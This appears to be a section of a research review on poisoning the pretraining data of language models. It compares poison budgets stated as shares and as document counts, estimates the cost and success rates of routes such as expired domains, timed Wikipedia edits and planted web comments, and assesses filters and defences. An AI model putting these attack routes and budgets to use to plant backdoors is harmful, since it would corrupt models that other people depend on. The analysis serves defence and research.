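A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be about 58 times the largest in the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues. An attacker who had to write 0.1% of it would need 15 billion tokens. An attacker who needed 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each would have to write 420,000 tokens, or 0.0000028% of the corpus. A larger corpus therefore looks safer if the budget is a share of the data, but more exposed if it is a number of documents.

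These figures are calculated, since nobody has published the number of documents needed at that scale. They also exaggerate the effect of changing the unit from a percentage to a count, because 0.1% was an assumed budget and the gibberish backdoor still worked at 0.001%. The table converts several assumptions about this backdoor into numbers of 1,680-token documents.

| Assumption | Documents for 260 billion tokens | Documents for 15 trillion tokens |
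|---|---|---|
| The attacker must write 0.1% of the tokens | 155,000 | 8.9 million |
| The attacker must write 0.001% | 1,500 | 89,000 |
| The attacker must match the share that worked in the largest run | 250 | 14,400 |
| The number needed grows as fast as the experiments allow | 250 | 670 |
| The number needed is constant | 250 | 250 |

The fourth row supposes that the attack needed just over 100 documents on the smallest dataset and 250 on the largest, and that the same trend continues:

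$$250 \times \left(\frac{15\text{ trillion}}{260\text{ billion}}\right)^{0.243} \approx 670.$$

Changing the unit explains only the drop from 14,400 documents to 250. The rest of the gap comes from replacing an assumed budget with one that worked in an experiment.

### Does a larger corpus give attackers more openings?

Souly and colleagues argue that attacks get easier as models grow, because a larger dataset offers more places to plant poison while the attacker needs no more of it. Whether this follows depends on how the corpus grows. Suppose the developer picks $M$ documents at random from the $W$ available on the web. If the attack needs $P$ poisoned documents in the corpus, the attacker must on average plant

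$$T = P \times \frac{W}{M}.$$

With $P$ fixed at 250, the attacker must plant 25,000 documents if the developer uses 1% of the web, but only 2,500 if the developer uses 10%, so the larger corpus is more exposed. If the attack instead needs a fixed share $r$ of the corpus, then $P = rM$ and $T = rW$, so taking a larger sample of the same web does not change the number of documents the attacker must plant.

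The added exposure disappears if the developer enlarges the corpus with licensed books or repeated data, or if the web has grown as fast as the corpus. It also disappears for an attacker who controls a single source that the corpus already includes in full.

### What can an attacker supply?

The expired domains that Carlini and colleagues priced at $60 a year would give an attacker about 40,000 images in LAION-400M, forty times as many as they used in their test attack. But the attacker can't change the captions, so they have to find domains whose images already have captions that suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues budgeted $1,000 to buy such domains for their test. Besides the misclassification attack, they tested one that made a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

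Buying an expired domain affects only people who download the images afterwards. Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains for each dataset, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already tried this and found none. The one suspicious domain in their check of an older dataset belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

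Their second route was Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which are made by copying articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it is copied and rely on editors not to remove the change in time. The researchers estimated that 6.5% of such edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot, with a range of 0.95% to 25.3% for other languages. At the English rate, an attacker who needs 250 documents would have to attempt about 3,850 edits, while one who needs a share of the whole training set would have to edit a large part of the encyclopedia. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, and they did not account for editing limits or account bans, which they expected to lower the success rate.

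Developers can block much of this poisoning. Six of the image datasets now publish a digital fingerprint of each image, so downloaders can reject any file that has changed. This check stops the domain attack completely but also rejects images that someone has merely resized. Of 2.9 million images still online from a 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Holding each Wikipedia snapshot for a day before release would give editors time to reverse about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes.

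An attacker can post comments on other people's web pages without owning anything. The attacker can't control which pages survive, so the roughly 190,000 attempts implied by Graf and colleagues' estimate give only an even chance of reaching 250 documents. A 95% chance requires about 11% more attempts. The poison made little difference to survival: pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments.

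Graf and colleagues note that their estimated success rate, 0.13%, is higher than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of a modern corpus. This comparison understates the exposure, because 0.13% is a share of the pages crawled, while 0.067% is a share of the much smaller number kept. However, they may have counted comment sections that block automated posting, which would make their estimate too high.

Advertisements also place an outsider's text on many pages, but they don't work as a route for poison because text-based crawlers store a version of the page without that text. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish poison behind the 250-document figure but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in natural prose.

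### Does planted text change the model?

Graf and colleagues also pretrained models on question-and-answer pairs that favoured one company over a rival. They used fixed poisoning rates but gave larger models proportionally more data, so their results can also be compared by count. The table shows how many percentage points the poison shifted the models towards the attacker's preferred company. The token counts are calculated from the rates and the size of each dataset.

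| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Share of tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 |

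After pretraining, the shift rises with the number of poisoned tokens and then levels off, even though the poisoned shares don't rise in the same order. At a poisoned share of 0.001%, the attack, which had no trigger, shifted the larger model almost four times as far as the smaller one. We would expect this if the effect depended on the number of poisoned tokens. But the larger model may also have learned more from each example, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

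Fine-tuning on clean data changed the picture. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%.

Public campaigns to poison AI training data grew in 2026, but there is little evidence that they have affected any model's training. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 564 distinct documents from three tools used in these campaigns in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. Only 14 came from a service built to poison training data, and the rest from pages designed to waste crawlers' time. The researchers also searched 443 million documents of FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, and found one page from these tools. They did not train any models on the material.

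It means little that 564 is more than twice 250, because the documents in the pretraining experiments all taught the same link between a trigger and gibberish, while these contain assorted errors and nonsense. Poison without a common target is closer to an availability attack, where the poisoned share of the training data matters more.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that one campaign got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a page it has just retrieved, so this doesn't show that the claim entered a model's training data.

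### How good does a filter have to be?

Suppose a developer has a billion documents and a filter that catches 99% of poisoned ones. If the attacker has planted a million documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, 10,000 get through. If the attacker has planted 250, two or three do. An attack that needs few documents takes little effort, but an attacker who plants only the number needed will have too few if the filter removes any.

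This weakens the argument that filters need near-perfect recall (the share of poison they catch) because so few documents are enough. In the pretraining experiments, 100 documents failed at every model size. Against an attacker who plants exactly 250, a filter that catches 60% would leave only 100. The attacker can respond by planting more. To leave no more than 100 of $A$ planted documents, the filter needs a recall of at least

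$$1 - \frac{100}{A}.$$

| Documents planted | Left by a 90% filter | Left by a 99% filter | Recall needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 2 or 3 | 60% |
| 25,000 | 2,500 | 250 | 99.6% |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99.99% |

How good the filter must be depends on how much the attacker can supply. An attacker needs 25,000 poisoned documents to get 250 past a filter that catches 99% of them, and 25,000 is still only 0.0025% of the corpus. But an attacker who posts comments would have to try about 19 million pages, up from about 190,000, if such a filter were added to the existing ones.

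The calculation assumes that the filter has the same chance of catching each poisoned document. One attacker's documents tend to resemble one another, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or hardly any. The attacker described by Graf and colleagues can also test documents on publicly released filters before planting them. In the tests by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, about two-thirds of the samples from the poisoning service contained errors, yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a standard set of filters, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. Those filters check whether a file looks like code, so they don't detect mistakes in its logic. A filter's 99% recall on known poison is therefore weak evidence of how well it will catch new kinds.

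A filter also flags some clean documents by mistake. If it flags 1% of them, the developer loses about 10 million documents. With 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, only about one flagged document in 40,000 is poisoned, compared with about one in 11 if there are a million. A developer can usually accept discarding 1% of a pretraining corpus unread, but nobody could read 10 million documents to find out whether an attack had taken place.

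Filtering may also remove much more of some kinds of text than others. FineWeb's filters kept 13.0% of the poisoning service's prose but only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation. If a filter removes most of the genuine text on a subject, any poison it misses makes up a larger share of the training data on that subject.

### Defences tested at higher rates

Researchers have tested many defences with far more poison than a web-scale attacker would need. Das and colleagues call rates of up to 5% low, but 5% of a billion-document corpus is 50 million documents.

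*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compares each training image with a small set of images that experts have verified as clean or poisoned. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the data, the method found at least 480 of them against three targeted attacks and discarded less than 2% of the training set. If the same 96% recall held for 250 poisoned documents in a billion, about ten would remain, too few for the gibberish backdoor.

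The verified examples are hard to get. If 1% of the images in a set are poisoned, finding five takes about 500 random checks. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, it would take about 20 million. The developer would need another way to find them, such as investigating a model that had already misbehaved.

A low poisoning rate makes some other defences easier to use. Many of them start from a set of examples that the developer believes to be clean, and Han and colleagues cite a detector that did worse than chance when one of its 100 trusted images was poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 1%, 100 randomly chosen images include at least one poisoned image 63% of the time. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, the chance that 100 randomly chosen documents include one is 0.0025%.

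Defences that look for unusual patterns across the whole dataset have the opposite problem. Suppose the clean data have a variance of 1 along some direction, and the poison forms a similar cluster $v$ standard deviations away. If the poison makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, the total variance is

$$1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,v^2.$$

With 5% poison placed six standard deviations from the clean mean, the variance rises from 1 to 2.7, which is easy to notice. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, it rises by only 0.000009, less than the typical measurement error of about 0.00004 due to chance. A defence of this kind could therefore succeed in every test at 5% and still be useless against a small, fixed number of poisoned documents.

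Deep Partition Aggregation states its guarantee as a count, but protecting against 250 inserted documents would require training at least 500 separate models. Souly and colleagues call for defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned examples. To test such a defence, researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean data, as Souly and colleagues did when testing the attack.

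### How official assessments state the risk

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a series of assessments for policymakers, with guidance from more than 100 experts. The series now expresses the poisoning risk as a count, stating that as few as 250 malicious documents can let an attacker trigger unwanted behaviour with specific prompts. This accurately describes an experimental result, but a reader could take it to cover any behaviour in any model, which goes well beyond what the experiment tested.

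Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people unprotected. The 250-document result is a reason not to rely on corpus size for protection, but it is a weak basis for choosing a particular defence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that the series doesn't examine technical countermeasures at length.

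A poison budget stated as a share can also mislead, because a small share of a large corpus can be many documents. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), described the agent backdoor as needing only 0.1% of the pretraining text. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be about 75 million documents of the length used in the experiment.

### What should a paper report?

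Souly and colleagues observe that earlier papers on poisoning after pretraining often gave the poisoning rate without the number of examples. Giving only the number would also be a problem, because readers couldn't work out the rate. The table lists what another researcher needs to convert a budget between the two.

| What to report | What a reader can then work out |
|---|---|
| Number of poisoned documents and their average length in tokens | The budget in either unit |
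| Number of clean documents and tokens, in total and on the targeted subject | The poisoning rate overall and within the subject |
| Number of distinct poisoned documents and of passes over the data | How often the model saw the poison, and how varied it was |
| Batch size and the placement of the poison | How many training steps contained poison |
| The largest amount that failed and the smallest that worked | A range for the poison requirement |
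| Number of attempts for each document that reached the training set, and their cost | What a real attacker would have to spend |
| For a defence, the share of poison caught and of clean data discarded | What would remain at another poison count |

The paper should also describe what the clean data contain, since Clarke and colleagues found that this can decide whether the same poison works.

To show which figure carries over to a larger dataset, researchers also need to repeat the runs with more clean data.
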